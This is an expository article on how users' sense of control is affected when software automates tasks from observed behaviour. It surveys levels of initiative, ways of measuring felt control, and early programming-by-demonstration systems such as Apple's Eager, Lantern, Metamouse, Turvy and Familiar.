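# Users' sense of lost control when software automates tasks from observed behaviour

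## Automation from observed behaviour and the feeling of control

Some software records what a person does on a computer, infers a pattern, and prepares or carries out the next steps without waiting for a command. Suppose a woman is renaming forty photographs one at a time as "Lisbon 01", "Lisbon 02", "Lisbon 03". After the third file, a program running in the background can work out the remaining names. It might offer to rename the other files, or it might rename them without asking. Either way she saves the same typing, but she may no longer feel that she decides what happens to her files. This problem goes back at least to an early test of Apple's Eager, a program that took over repetitive tasks. Every subject was reportedly uncomfortable when it did so.

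Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) call software that automates tasks from observed behaviour a proactive assistant. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that the word is used loosely, for simple reminders and recommendations as well as for systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "without an explicit request", which can apply to everything a program does or to only part of it.

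### Four steps, asked for or not

The program renames the photographs in four steps. It observes the user, logging each old name and each new one. It infers a pattern: the same word every time, with a number that rises by one. It prepares an action by computing the names "Lisbon 04" to "Lisbon 40". Then it carries out the action by writing those names to the disk. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made a similar division earlier, separating acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate one of these functions and leave the others to the person.

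Inference is unreliable in this example because three cases fit more than one rule. She may mean to number all forty photographs, or only those she took before a day trip to Sintra.

She may also have asked for some of the steps and not others. If she clicks a button marked "learn from what I do", she has requested the observing, but not necessarily the renaming. Another program might log her work without telling her, but change nothing until she presses "finish for me". Or she may have given a general permission in March and forgotten it by August. Phone keyboards are a similar, smaller case. They propose completions and correct typos, as the textbook chapter *Automation* notes, but only the corrections change what the person has typed.

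In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built this separation into SpotMe, a browser extension that helps people explore a data dashboard by drawing on the screen, the user's speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. One group of controls sets what SpotMe may perceive. Another caps its participation at Silence, Ask (it may ask whether the user wants help) or Assist (it may help directly). A third turns particular kinds of help on and off. A user can therefore leave every sensor on and still forbid all unrequested help. Khan and colleagues argue that existing interfaces often combine these choices into a single setting for how proactive the software should be. With such a setting, a user who wants fewer interruptions may have to accept an assistant that knows less about her work.

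### A ladder of initiative

A program that has detected the pattern can stop at several points between doing nothing and doing the whole task. The table illustrates each point with the photographs example.

| Rung | What the program does after the third photograph | What follows if she does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing that she can see | She renames the rest by hand |
| Show a prediction | Displays "Lisbon 04" in grey beside the next file | The file keeps its old name |
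| Offer | Asks whether she would like help with the rest | No names change |
| Ask for approval | Lists all 37 old and new names above an "apply" button | No names change |
| Act and report | Renames the 37 files, then displays a notice with an "undo" button | The new names stand |
| Act silently | Renames the 37 files and displays nothing | The new names stand, and she may not notice for weeks |

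The biggest jump is from asking for approval to acting and then reporting, because her inaction, which until then kept the old names, now confirms the new ones. An older scale has a position at this boundary. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 as a list of levels running from full human control to full computer control, and PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised form. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human disapproves. On a home computer, the second might be a ten-second countdown with a "cancel" button, which would treat a person who was out of the room as having consented.

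Other authors divide the ladder differently. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses four tiers: None, Notification, Suggestion and Intervention. Notification and Suggestion both leave confirmation to the user, and differ only in how directly the agent gives its advice. Oh and colleagues have three depths, which they call prepare, suggest and execute. Their "prepare" captures a distinction that the table leaves out, since a silent program may be idle or may already have all 37 names waiting. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead describe the person's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that its capabilities do not determine that level. The example supports their argument, since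 the same pattern-finding code would work on all six rungs.

One current rule that designers could use appears in the agent instructions printed in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests how well personal agents remember people's preferences about interaction. The instructions mark a step as "key" if it is irreversible, affects another person or spends money. They exempt a change to the user's own records if the user has just requested it and a further change could undo it. Renaming private photographs unasked appears to meet none of the criteria for a key step, but the exemption doesn't cover it either, because the user didn't request it. The rule is also based on what a user could lose, and a user who can restore every name with one click may still feel that the program bypassed her.

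### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is a user's sense that they decide what the software does, while actual control is their ability to permit, stop, correct or reverse its actions. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) make much the same distinction between "experiential" and "material" agency in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* They reviewed 161 papers from three decades of research and noted that few explicitly distinguished the two.

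Felt control and actual control can each exist without the other. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) mentions the example of a fake crosswalk button. A pedestrian presses it and believes she changed the lights, though they change on their own schedule. The reverse would happen if the renaming program kept all the old names and one command could restore them, but the command was in a submenu the user had never opened. She would have full actual control over the result, but as far as she could tell, the old names would be gone.

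The two cases call for opposite remedies. Learning the truth about the hidden command increases her sense of control, but learning the truth about the crosswalk button would reduce it. Researchers who measure only how in control users feel cannot tell which kind of design produced the feeling, and they may give a high score to a control that does nothing.

People also dislike proactive software for reasons separate from control, and studies often mix these reasons together. One reason is annoyance. A message that pops up while she is typing interrupts her whatever it offers, and *Precision Proactivity* (2025) treats badly timed help as a source of frustration for that reason. Another is worry about being watched. She might object to the log of her file names even if the program never acted on it. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) records this unease in the phrase "someone looking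 over my shoulder" and measures perceived control separately. A third reason is distrust after an error. If the program labels the Sintra pictures "Lisbon", she may check everything it does from then on. *Proactive Computing* (2026) describes trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach her goals under uncertainty, and warns that wrong or badly timed interventions can quickly erode it.

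Suppose the program waits for a pause in the user's work, keeps a log that she knows about and does not mind, and gets every name right. She then has no cause for annoyance, worry or distrust. If she still minds finding that the program has renamed her files, her objection is to a loss of felt control. In real complaints these four reactions are rarely so easy to separate, partly because one may cause another. *Precision Proactivity* notes that very frequent interventions can reduce users' perceived autonomy as well as irritate them. A test subject who says only "I didn't like it when it took over" could mean any of the four.

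### How researchers measure felt control

The most immediate evidence is what people say while they work. In a think-aloud session, a researcher records participants as they describe what they are doing, which captures their reactions before they have had time to revise them. But few people talk aloud while organising their own files, and Khan and colleagues present what they saw in such sessions as observations from a staged protocol and do not claim that it shows natural use. Their assistant also used the speech as input, so a participant's remark about the software could change what the software did next.

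Interviews have the best chance of separating annoyance from loss of control, because the researcher can ask follow-up questions. But they rely on memory, or on imagination when participants talk about the future. In the SpotMe study, participants chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Khan and colleagues do not treat those choices as stable preferences, because participants made them at the end of a single session of about ninety minutes on a researcher's machine.

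Rating scales ask participants how much they agree, often from 1 to 7, with a statement such as "I felt in control". They make it easy to compare two versions of a program if everyone understands the statement in the same way, but participants may not. Only 58 of the 161 papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed explicitly defined autonomy or agency, and participants have even less guidance. A participant who marks a 3 may mean that she did not do the renaming herself, that she had no say in it, or that she dislikes the names. Standard questionnaires do not solve the problem either. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers have validated two common ones, the System Usability Scale and the User Experience Questionnaire, only on software that waits for commands.

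Researchers can also count how many people switch the feature off, rather than rely on what they say. The count is hard to fake, but people may leave a feature on because they like it or because they never found the switch. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people may also value a control they never use, since it might prove useful one day. Responses to individual suggestions are also hard to interpret. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns that someone who dismisses a suggestion once may welcome it another day, and that accepting a suggestion does not prove that it helped.

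Psychologists use timing judgements to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and, through them, their effects. These measures rely on intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, explain that this method captures the feeling of agency in the moment, whereas a rating scale captures the judgement a person forms afterwards. The two can disagree, so neither can replace the other. The method requires a voluntary action, which limits its use for software that acts unasked. When a program renames 37 files on its own, for example, there is no keypress to time from. One definition of agency that Didion and colleagues discuss also requires an intentional action by the person, so it excludes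 recommender systems and many autonomous systems.

### Override, transparency and autonomy

Override is one of three design questions that recur wherever software acts on what it has observed. It concerns whether a person can stop, correct or undo an automated action, and how much effort that takes. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, call this effort granularity of control, meaning the number of actions a person needs to get the effect she wants. They want automated behaviour to be predictable and easy to reverse. They also want people to be able to see where they can step in, try doing so safely, and know how control is shared, without paying much attention.

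When a user overrides an automated system, the system may not be able to tell whether the change is meant to last. Someone who switches off a motion-sensor lamp by hand may want darkness for the length of a film or may want the sensor disabled for good. Schmidt and Herrmann insist that a design make clear whether a change is a temporary exception or a new setting. The same ambiguity arises if a user presses "stop" at the twelfth file while a program is processing her photographs. She also has to notice what the program is doing before she can stop it, so an "undo" command is of little use at the highest level of automation, where the program acts without telling her.

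Transparency concerns whether a person can find out what the program recorded, what it inferred, what it did and why. SpotMe's Audit panel is one example of how a system might provide this. For each decision, it lists what each input captured, how the system interpreted the situation, and how it weighed acting against staying silent. It also logs selected occasions when the system did nothing, because users otherwise cannot distinguish an assistant that is deliberately staying silent from one that has stopped following. The entries are explanations written for users, not a trace of the model's internal reasoning. Reading an entry does not change what the system will do next time, and Khan and colleagues treat inspecting a decision as separate from setting future policy.

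Autonomy is the hardest of the three to define, partly because engineers also use the word for machines. Feng and colleagues use it to mean how far developers intend an agent to operate without its user. The design question is about the user's autonomy, which depends on which decisions stay with her and whether the results fit her goals and values. Bennett and colleagues find that the word covers several ideas, including carrying out a task oneself, making the decisions about it, and getting an outcome in line with one's values. A program that finishes the renaming takes over carrying out the task, but may still leave the user with the decisions and an outcome that fits her values.

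Researchers disagree about whether she loses any autonomy when a program finishes renaming her photographs. Some of the research that Bennett and colleagues review draws on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation in which autonomy depends more on whether something fits a person's values than on whether she has a choice. By that standard, a woman who hates renaming files loses nothing. Other researchers in the review argue that people who make the decisions but don't carry out the task lose some of their agency and the flexibility to adapt as they go. For example, if she did the renaming herself, she might have begun to name the pictures after the people in them by the fifteenth. A program that takes over after the third settles the naming scheme before she can change her mind.

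## Eager, the HyperCard agent that wrote programs from repeated actions

Allen Cypher developed Eager at Apple at the end of the 1980s. It was meant to remove repetitive chores in HyperCard, a Macintosh program in which people built "stacks" of linked on-screen cards that held text, pictures and buttons. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) gives the example of someone whose department decides to meet every Monday. She has to paste the meeting into her calendar week by week because she doesn't know how to write a program to do it.

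The usual remedy was a macro, a stored sequence of user actions that the computer can replay. Macros replay too literally for many chores. A simple macro recorder stores a click as a screen position, so the macro fails once the user moves the icon she clicked. Similarly, if she records herself selecting "William" in "Dear William", the macro can't select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter, because it has no rule for selecting whatever follows "Dear".

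Eager used programming by demonstration, in which a user creates a program by performing a task and the system generalises from her actions. Most earlier systems of this kind required the user to announce the start of a demonstration and answer questions about it afterwards. Eager required neither. It was always on and got all its information by recording the user's ordinary work.

### How Eager found a loop

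Eager ran in the background while a modified version of HyperCard sent it each user action as a high-level event, which named the command and the object instead of the mouse movement. For example, HyperCard sent a click on the button named "Phone", where a macro recorder would store a click at position (28,142).

Each time an event arrived, Eager searched back through the history for a similar one. Two events counted as similar if they used the same type of command and their objects fitted a regular pattern, such as button 6 and button 7, or Tuesday and Wednesday.

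Eager then made the strong assumption that the two similar events began consecutive rounds of a loop. If event *j* resembled an earlier event *i*, the loop had *n* = *j* − *i* steps, and events *i* to *j* − 1 formed the first round. Eager compared event *j* + 1 with event *i* + 1, and so on through the round. If every pair fitted some pattern, it treated the sequence as a loop and predicted event *j* + *n*, the start of the third round. If any pair fitted no pattern, it assumed that the user was not doing a repetitive task.

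Because of this assumption, Eager could not learn a task that contained an "if" or a loop inside a loop. It also missed repetitions spread over time, such as typing the date at the top of every new letter. Some tasks depend on a judgement that no log of events contains. Cypher's example is a user who removes former friends from a list of names. If Eager had considered tasks of all these kinds, many more rules could have explained the same few actions.

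When Eager compared a user's actions, it required exact matches only for major commands such as cutting, pasting and typing. HyperCard offered many ways of moving between cards, and Eager treated any two routes as equivalent if they ended at the same card.

### Patterns in numbers and text

Eager checked numbers for constants, consecutive integers, evenly spaced sequences, and sequences evenly spaced within some tolerance. It allowed the tolerance because people place objects on a screen inexactly. If a user put three buttons at the horizontal positions 50, 72 and 91, Eager would read them as 20*i* + 30 with a tolerance of 2. For *i* = 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 50, 70 and 90, so the real positions are off by 0, 2 and 1. The formula puts the fourth button at 110.

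Other rules fit the same three numbers. The formula 21*i* + 30 gives 51, 72 and 93, which are also within 2 of the real positions. It puts the fourth button at 114, and few people would see the difference from the first formula's position. By the twentieth button the two formulas give 430 and 450, a gap of 20 pixels. A user therefore can't tell from one plausible prediction which rule the program will follow for the rest of the task.

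Eager split each text string into runs of letters, digits, punctuation and spaces, and looked for a pattern in the parts. It could recognise alphabetical and numerical order, changes in capitals or spacing, and familiar series such as the days of the week and Roman numerals. When a user replaced text, Eager compared the new text with both the old text and the replacement from the previous round.

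Exact numbers can be ambiguous too. In a paper for a Moscow workshop, Cypher (1991) imagined a user who drags button 1 from (0,21) to (80,21) and button 2 from (16,50) to (96,50). She may be moving every button 80 pixels to the right, or moving button *i* to horizontal position 80 + 16(*i* − 1). If the buttons are both named "Next Step", she may want to move only buttons with that name. Most systems of the time resolved such ambiguities by asking the user to confirm each generalisation, which Cypher considered tedious and intrusive.

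### An example with message subjects

Cypher's 1993 book chapter, also titled *Eager*, describes one task. A user has a stack of messages, one per card, and wants a numbered list of their subjects. She copies the first subject, goes to the list, types "1. ", pastes the subject and moves to the second message. She repeats these steps for the second subject. When she reaches the third message, an icon appears and the third subject turns green.

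| Step | First message | Second message | Rule that fits both | Eager's next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the subject | "Trial info", words 2 to 3 of the line | "Some more good ideas", words 2 to 5 of the line | From the second word to the last, one card further on | She will select the third subject |
| Type the number | "1. " | "2. " | The next whole number, in the same format | She will type "3. " |
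| Paste | The first subject | The second subject | Paste what she has just copied | She will paste |
| Move on | To the second message | To the third message | One message further on | She will go to the fourth message |

The first row shows why Eager needed more information than the event alone. The selection ended at word 3 in one message and word 5 in the next, so the word numbers alone would also fit a rule in which each selection ends two words later than the previous one. But HyperCard also reported that the lines contained three and five words, so Eager inferred that the user was selecting everything after the first word.

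She does the third message by hand, and Eager correctly predicts each step. When it also predicts her move to the fourth message, she clicks the icon and chooses "Finish The Task" in a dialog box. Eager then writes a program in HyperCard's scripting language and runs it for the remaining messages.

### Anticipation and the missing end of the loop

Eager highlighted in green the menu item, button or text that it predicted the user would choose next, but it did not press or select anything. Cypher called this highlighting "anticipation". If the user chose the green item, she confirmed the rule behind the prediction without having to answer a question. If she chose something else, Eager used her choice to look for a better rule.

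Anticipation was easier to understand than a written description, because users could see which button was green but might not know what the numbers meant in "click on the button at (16,50)". It also showed a general rule through its next instance, for example by highlighting button 3 instead of displaying a formula about button *i*. Users could check the rule without extra work, since each step they took while watching the highlights was part of the task.

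In terms of the levels of initiative in the photographs example, Eager showed a prediction and made an offer. It changed nothing in the user's stack until she clicked. By contrast, Lantern, a program of the same period, customised the interface without asking for consent.

Anticipation also could not show where a loop would stop. Each green highlight marked the next action, but at the end of a loop there is no next action to highlight. Two programs can share the next thirty steps and differ only on the thirty-first, and until then their highlights will be identical. Cypher imagines a user who expects a system to delete the documents in one folder and then watches it delete every document on the disk. The highlights she saw in the first folder would all have been correct.

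Eager dealt with this problem by stopping early, at the end of the first container it reached. It could identify containers because its stored knowledge of HyperCard included which objects were parts of which others. A loop over cards ended at the last card in the stack, and a loop that made a column of buttons ended at the bottom of the card. *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration* (Paynter, 2000) describes the rule in terms of observable behaviour, saying that Eager continued until it could not predict another action or caused an error. Cypher thought Eager could reasonably ask the user whether to continue into the next container, although this would have been an exception to its principle of never asking for information.

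The conservative rule limited the damage, but when the user clicked the icon, she still couldn't tell from the highlights how many steps would follow. The highlights were good evidence only of the next step.

### Seven first-time users

Shifteh Karimi ran the user study to find out how people react when they first encounter Eager. Seven people each received three repetitive tasks to do in HyperCard. Nobody told them about Eager, so the icon and the green highlights appeared without explanation while they worked.

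The participants performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. They used different strategies, and some changed their method between rounds. One went to the end of a stack with the "Next" button and later switched to the "Last" command. Others went past the card they wanted and came back. Paynter later criticised Eager for not tolerating mistakes in demonstrations, but in this study it at least handled small navigation errors that participants corrected themselves.

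Three participants clicked the icon as soon as it appeared. Three noticed it, did several more steps by hand, and then clicked. One did all the tasks by hand. Some participants' remarks as they worked show that they understood the highlights. "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do," one said, then added, "Now I get it." Cypher concluded that first-time users could generally work out how to use Eager without instruction.

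He then listed the interface's failings, beginning with the one that had struck him most: "all subjects were uncomfortable with giving up control when Eager took over".

### What the discomfort could have been

Eager watched and generalised without being asked, but it ran a program only after the user clicked. Participants were therefore uneasy about automation they had started themselves, and the study provides no direct evidence about software that completes a task unasked. The words "took over" suggest a program that acted by itself, and Cypher's shortest descriptions of Eager give the same impression. The abstract of the CHI paper begins with a system that detects a pattern and "writes a program to complete the iteration". The introduction to his project page, *Eager*, is similar, and both mention the user's decision only later.

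It is less clear how much the participants had agreed to. The three who clicked at once had no instructions, and the icon showed a man sitting in a chair, so they can hardly have known that clicking it would hand their task to a program. The "Finish The Task" option in the 1993 example makes the choice explicit, but neither the paper nor the chapter establishes whether the participants saw that dialog box. These three users' discomfort may have been partly surprise.

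Surprise is a weaker explanation for the discomfort of the three who first did more steps by hand, because they could compare the highlights with their own actions before they clicked. If they were as uncomfortable as the others, a correct preview was not enough to make them feel in control. Cypher doesn't compare the two groups, but his "all" implies that both felt some discomfort.

Several other explanations fit. A participant might have worried that Eager would damage the stack, not known when it would stop, or disliked watching the computer do what she had been doing a moment earlier. Only the last is a loss of felt control without a practical worry. Participants' remarks about the takeover might have shown which explanation was right, but the CHI paper and the chapter quote only remarks about the highlighting. The abstract for Cypher's October 1991 talk at Stanford, *Eager*, advertised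 videos of users' reactions during the study, so more evidence did exist.

### How far "all subjects" goes

The participant who never clicked is a problem for the claim, because Eager never took over that person's task. "All subjects" may have meant the six who clicked. Someone may have demonstrated the takeover to the seventh afterwards, or the seventh may have noticed the offer and disliked the idea of accepting it. This person may also never have seen the icon, since some participants missed it when it first appeared, especially on a busy background. Neither account of the study resolves this, so it is safer to count six people who experienced a takeover and were uncomfortable with it.

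Even a small sample is informative when everyone in it reacts the same way. Suppose a share *p* of all potential users would be uncomfortable. The chance that seven people chosen at random would all be uncomfortable is *p*⁷, which falls below 5 per cent when *p* is less than about 0.65. With six people the threshold is about 0.61. On that reasoning, discomfort was probably a majority reaction, but a third of users might not have minded. The calculation assumes random selection, and Cypher doesn't describe how the participants were chosen.

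Cypher reports no rating scale for the discomfort, so a moment's unease and serious distress would count equally. The study also had no comparison group. Karimi could have asked other participants to run a macro they had recorded themselves, or a script a colleague had written for them. If they had been just as uncomfortable, the cause would have been fast automation in general, and Eager's learning from observation would have contributed little.

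The same study also found some acceptance of Eager. Six of the seven people handed a task to it, three of them immediately, although nobody had explained the program to them. Curiosity may account for their first click. Their behaviour on the second and third tasks would have been more informative, because by then they knew what clicking did. If people who disliked the takeover kept using Eager, they presumably thought the saved effort was worth the discomfort. Cypher sorts the participants by when they clicked, but doesn't report how many of the 21 tasks they gave to Eager.

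### Backup copies, single steps and a cat

Cypher made two changes in response to the discomfort. The first was to have Eager save a copy of any stack before modifying it, so that a user could recover from an incorrect automation. Like the hidden restore command in the photographs example, this after-the-event override adds to the user's sense of control only if she knows about it, and Cypher doesn't explain how she would find out.

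A copy of the whole stack avoids a problem with the ordinary "undo" command that Erickson describes in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*. Undo works well when the user started the action and knows what it was. When software started it, she may not know how to reverse it, or may notice the change only after the clues to its cause have disappeared. Eager's user started the run but didn't choose its individual actions. With a full copy, she doesn't need to identify the action that went wrong, but going back to the copy would also discard everything Eager had done correctly.

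The second change was a stepping mode, in which Eager waited for the user to confirm each action. The user could stop it before a mistake happened and could see the loop run past its intended end, which users could not see in advance through anticipation. But if 37 messages remained and each took five steps, the user would have to approve 185 actions, and much of the benefit of automation would be gone. Paynter describes a more flexible arrangement, in which users could ask Eager for the next step, the next full round or the whole remainder. They could then watch one round closely before letting the program finish.

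The other changes dealt mainly with users' attention and understanding. In a few cases the icon had appeared too early because Eager had detected a simple but meaningless pattern. Cypher delayed it until the user had completed two full rounds, or three if the pattern was extremely simple. This reduced false alarms, and probably annoyance, but gave users no more control over the program once it was running. Some participants had not connected the character with the green highlights, so Cypher made the icon green as well. He also animated its first appearance because others had overlooked it.

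In the original design, the man in the chair began to clap when he had correctly anticipated a round, and some participants could not see what he had to do with repetitive tasks. Cypher replaced him with a cat, which he considered a less evocative image. When Eager took over, the picture showed the cat moving the mouse with its paw. The change was a response to confusion about the character, not to users' discomfort. The new picture made clear who was acting, but seeing something else hold the mouse might reassure some users and unsettle others.

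### The follow-up that Cypher planned

None of these changes had been tested when the CHI paper appeared. Cypher planned more user studies to find out whether the changes had fixed the problems, and a field study of regular Eager users. The field study would have measured how often Eager's automation didn't do what users intended, and how they reacted when this happened. It would also have looked at whether some people kept clicking the icon without checking the highlights first, as three of the seven had done.

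Two years later, Cypher's chapter described the same studies, still in the future tense. No title in the list *Allen Cypher's Publications* mentions a field study of Eager. The list includes an Apple technical report by Karimi and Cypher, *Eager: A User Study* (1989), which cannot contain the results of studies that Cypher was still planning in 1991. It also describes Kvavik, Karimi and colleagues (1994), in *User-centered processes and evaluation in product development*, as an Eager user study, though the title refers to product development in general, not to a test of the redesign. Cypher's next paper on automating tasks, *The Practical Use of Macro Recording* (1993), was about using ordinary macro recorders while editing a book manuscript.

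A field study would have been hard to run. HyperCard needed about 5,000 lines of additional code to report users' actions and display the highlights. Paynter lists the need for such changes to applications, and to the Macintosh operating system, among the reasons Eager never came into general use, so there was no group of experienced users to observe. The reported discomfort comes from people in their first session, and it may have faded with practice or grown after the first serious mistake.

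### How later authors cite the result

Published descriptions of Eager's design tend to be accurate. Erickson writes that the computer watches repeated actions and then "offers" a program to complete the task. Schlimmer and Hermens, who borrowed anticipation for their own note-taking software, explain in *Software Agents* (1993) that Eager's user clicks when she is confident enough. They call Eager non-intrusive but note that users could not adjust it.

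Accounts of the study have not consistently mentioned users' discomfort. In the Moscow paper, Cypher cites the 1989 report as evidence that beginners could use Eager without instruction, but doesn't mention that they disliked it taking over.

Paynter names two common criticisms of software agents, that they reduce the user's feeling of control and that they can take destructive actions on their own. He calls these "perceived and real loss of control" and writes that Cypher (1991) and a later thesis by David Maulsby reported them. For Eager, only the perceived loss has clear support. Cypher reports no case in which Eager damaged a participant's work, and the deleted disk was an imaginary example. Paynter considers both kinds of loss inevitable whenever people delegate to software or to another person, but thinks good design can reduce them.

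He also attributes the discomfort to Eager's inability to explain its predictions, which meant that users had to trust it and "did so reluctantly". *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications*, by Paynter and Witten, repeats this account and adds that anticipation could display only one action at a time. Their own system, Familiar, displayed a whole predicted round and could explain its reasoning in words. The diagnosis is plausible, particularly for people who could not tell when the loop would end, but Cypher never reported that participants had asked for an explanation. His own remedies let users stop Eager or undo its actions.

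## Other systems that learn by watching a demonstration

Eager showed its predictions, then required one click before finishing the task. Other designers let users approve or reject actions at different points. The two extremes were Lantern, which made changes first and let the user object afterwards, and Metamouse, which required approval for every action.

### Lantern, and undo as refusal

Barbara Staudt Lerner described Lantern in a 1989 technical report at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Cypher, Lantern customised the user interface without asking, an approach he called "radical", and abandoned a customisation if it detected the user undoing its effects.

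This design spares people questions and lets anyone who likes a change carry on working. But it treats leaving a change in place as accepting it. If such a program moves "Print" to the top of a menu because a user has printed every day for a week, she may not notice, or may think she moved it herself by accident. She may dislike the new position but find it quicker to get used to than to reverse. If she does move it back, she could mean "never rearrange my menus" or only "leave this one alone until I've finished". Cypher describes Lantern's design but not how people reacted to it, so it is unclear whether Lantern's users felt less in control than Eager's did.

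### Metamouse and approval at every step

Metamouse worked inside a simple drawing program. Maulsby and Witten's *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* describes a user who wants to sort the bars of a chart by height. She chooses "begin lesson" from a menu, and a cartoon turtle called Basil starts following her edits. She draws a horizontal line below the bars, drags it to the top of the shortest one, and moves that bar to the left. After each action, Metamouse marks the points where objects touch, using black tacks for contacts it classifies as essential and white tacks for those it classifies as accidental. She can click a tack to change its colour.

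When the user picks up the line for the second time, Metamouse detects the repeated action and offers to do the next step. Eager would wait for at least one more full round. Metamouse can offer help earlier because it asks her to approve each step, and she can reject a wrong guess with one click on "no". But she approves steps only during the lesson. If she later chooses the finished task from a menu, Metamouse sorts an entire new chart without asking, however many bars it has.

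Maulsby and Witten tried Metamouse on four pilot and three main participants: a graphic designer, three programmers and three geologists. Participants complained about its failures to predict. Few complained about its mistakes, and nobody complained that it predicted too eagerly. This looks like the opposite of the reaction to Eager, and step-by-step approval may be the reason, but there was no version without approvals for comparison. The program also crashed often, and Maulsby and Witten suspected that participants were too busy working out which guide lines to draw to mind the predictions.

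Approving every step did not give users full actual control either. If an object that Metamouse had first treated as unimportant turned out to matter in a later step, Metamouse reclassified the earlier contact as essential without notifying the user. It did so even if she had turned that tack white herself, so the finished program could contradict an answer she had given correctly.

### Turvy, an agent played by a person

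Metamouse's users wanted to give spoken instructions, but the program was too large and buggy to extend. *The Turvy Experience* describes how Maulsby tested the idea without building it. Participants edited a bibliography in Microsoft Word with the help of an agent called Turvy, which was really a researcher hidden behind a screen with a second keyboard and mouse. Written rules limited what the researcher could infer and which words he could recognise. Participants knew that Turvy was not a real program.

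Turvy needed less permission as a lesson went on. It watched the first example in silence, and when it recognised a repeated action, it asked if it could try. The first time it performed a step, it described the step aloud and asked for confirmation. After that it performed the step silently, and if it made no mistakes, it asked to do the rest. One task was to add a heading with the author's surname and the year to each of 18 entries. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) report that this took more than 110 mouse clicks, 70 key presses and 90 menu commands by hand. Turvy did nearly all the editing on 14 entries, with the other four serving as examples, and made an average of four mistakes that users had to correct.

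The main study had eight participants, including three secretaries and four computer scientists. Five talked to Turvy freely and invited it to take over. The other three worked quietly until Turvy interrupted them, then agreed to let it try. All eight said they would use Turvy if it were real. They liked its early predictions because these revealed errors before they became hard to correct. But they were concerned about its autonomy and the correctness of its work, and thought it would be "foolhardy" to leave it unsupervised.

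Participants supervising Turvy liked hearing it describe its actions but did not notice when it stopped doing so in later rounds. They could still see the edits on the screen but no longer heard the rule behind each one.

One of the four pilot participants refused to teach Turvy anything, believing that teaching an agent meant foreseeing every case, as a programmer must. The participant's stated objection was therefore to the effort of teaching, not to Turvy taking over.

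Maulsby also tried to measure confidence from what participants said. For each part of the session he counted commands to "do the rest" (*C*), normal responses (*P*), hesitations (*H*) and signs of confusion (*X*), and calculated

(2*C* + *P* − 2*H* − 4*X*) / (*C* + *P* + *H* + *X*).

Someone who told Turvy to "do the rest" once, responded normally three times, hesitated once and got confused once would score (2 + 3 − 2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.17. Maulsby chose the weights to expose trouble spots, so a negative score does not mean the person was unhappy overall. Scores fell on awkward cases, such as an author listed as "Michalski R. S." among others whose initials came first. The measure is only loosely related to felt control, because a user can say "do the rest" with complete confidence and still dislike watching it happen.

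The hidden researcher may have made people more accepting. Most participants said they trusted Turvy to understand speech because they knew it was human, and people may be less relaxed about letting a program edit their document than about letting another person do it.

### Teaching as a form of control

Lieberman and Maulsby drew on the Turvy study to argue for instructible agents, which learn from examples, comments and questions while the user works. They called such agents a "sweet spot" in the trade-off between convenience and control. Giving an agent complete instructions offers plenty of control but is much like programming, which many people find difficult. Leaving the agent to work out what matters is less tedious, but the agent will make mistakes. An instructible agent guesses from a few examples, and the user only has to explain the cases it gets wrong.

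Several of their design criteria concern control. Users should control the agent by teaching it, should be able to understand what it knows about the task, and should be free to ignore it and use the application as usual. When the agent can't explain an action, it should propose a reason instead of asking "Why did you do this?" This advice came from watching people struggle with Turvy's open questions. *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992), a report on the same study, likewise concludes that agents cannot rely on users to identify critical features without prompting.

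Teaching an agent lets a user influence what it does, but not necessarily when. Lieberman and Maulsby allow an instructible agent to make suggestions or automate actions "either on its own or at the user's behest". An agent could therefore learn a task perfectly from its user and then perform it at a moment she had not chosen. Eager's participants were uncomfortable at this stage, when the program had finished learning and took control.

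### Familiar and its ten users

Gordon Paynter designed Familiar for ordinary Macintosh applications, with Eager as his starting point. The user had to choose "Begin Recording" before demonstrating the task, partly because constant monitoring used up memory and changed how some applications behaved.

Familiar listed each predicted round in a separate window, in English-like commands. In Paynter and Witten's example, a user arranges files named after fruit into a row. She moves "plum" and then "peach", and Familiar predicts that she will select "peach" again. She clicks "help", and a balloon explains that the program expects the same file in every round. She clicks on the prediction to reject it, and Familiar proposes "apple", explaining that it now expects to go through all the files in the folder. She can then run one round or several, or type the number she wants.

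Paynter tested Familiar in August 1998 on ten volunteers, students or recent graduates, four of whom were computer novices. They used an earlier version that showed one step at a time until they asked for a full round. This version gave no explanations, and users could reject a prediction only by demonstrating the task again. Paynter added the explanations later, partly because of this test, so the results are not evidence that explaining predictions makes people feel more in control.

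Participants copied a printed calendar into a spreadsheet and converted a set of image files to another format. They first did smaller versions of these tasks without Familiar, then followed a tutorial. When Paynter ruled out selecting many items and applying one command to all of them, everyone chose Familiar over working by hand. All nine who attempted the calendar and all ten who attempted the images automated repeated steps.

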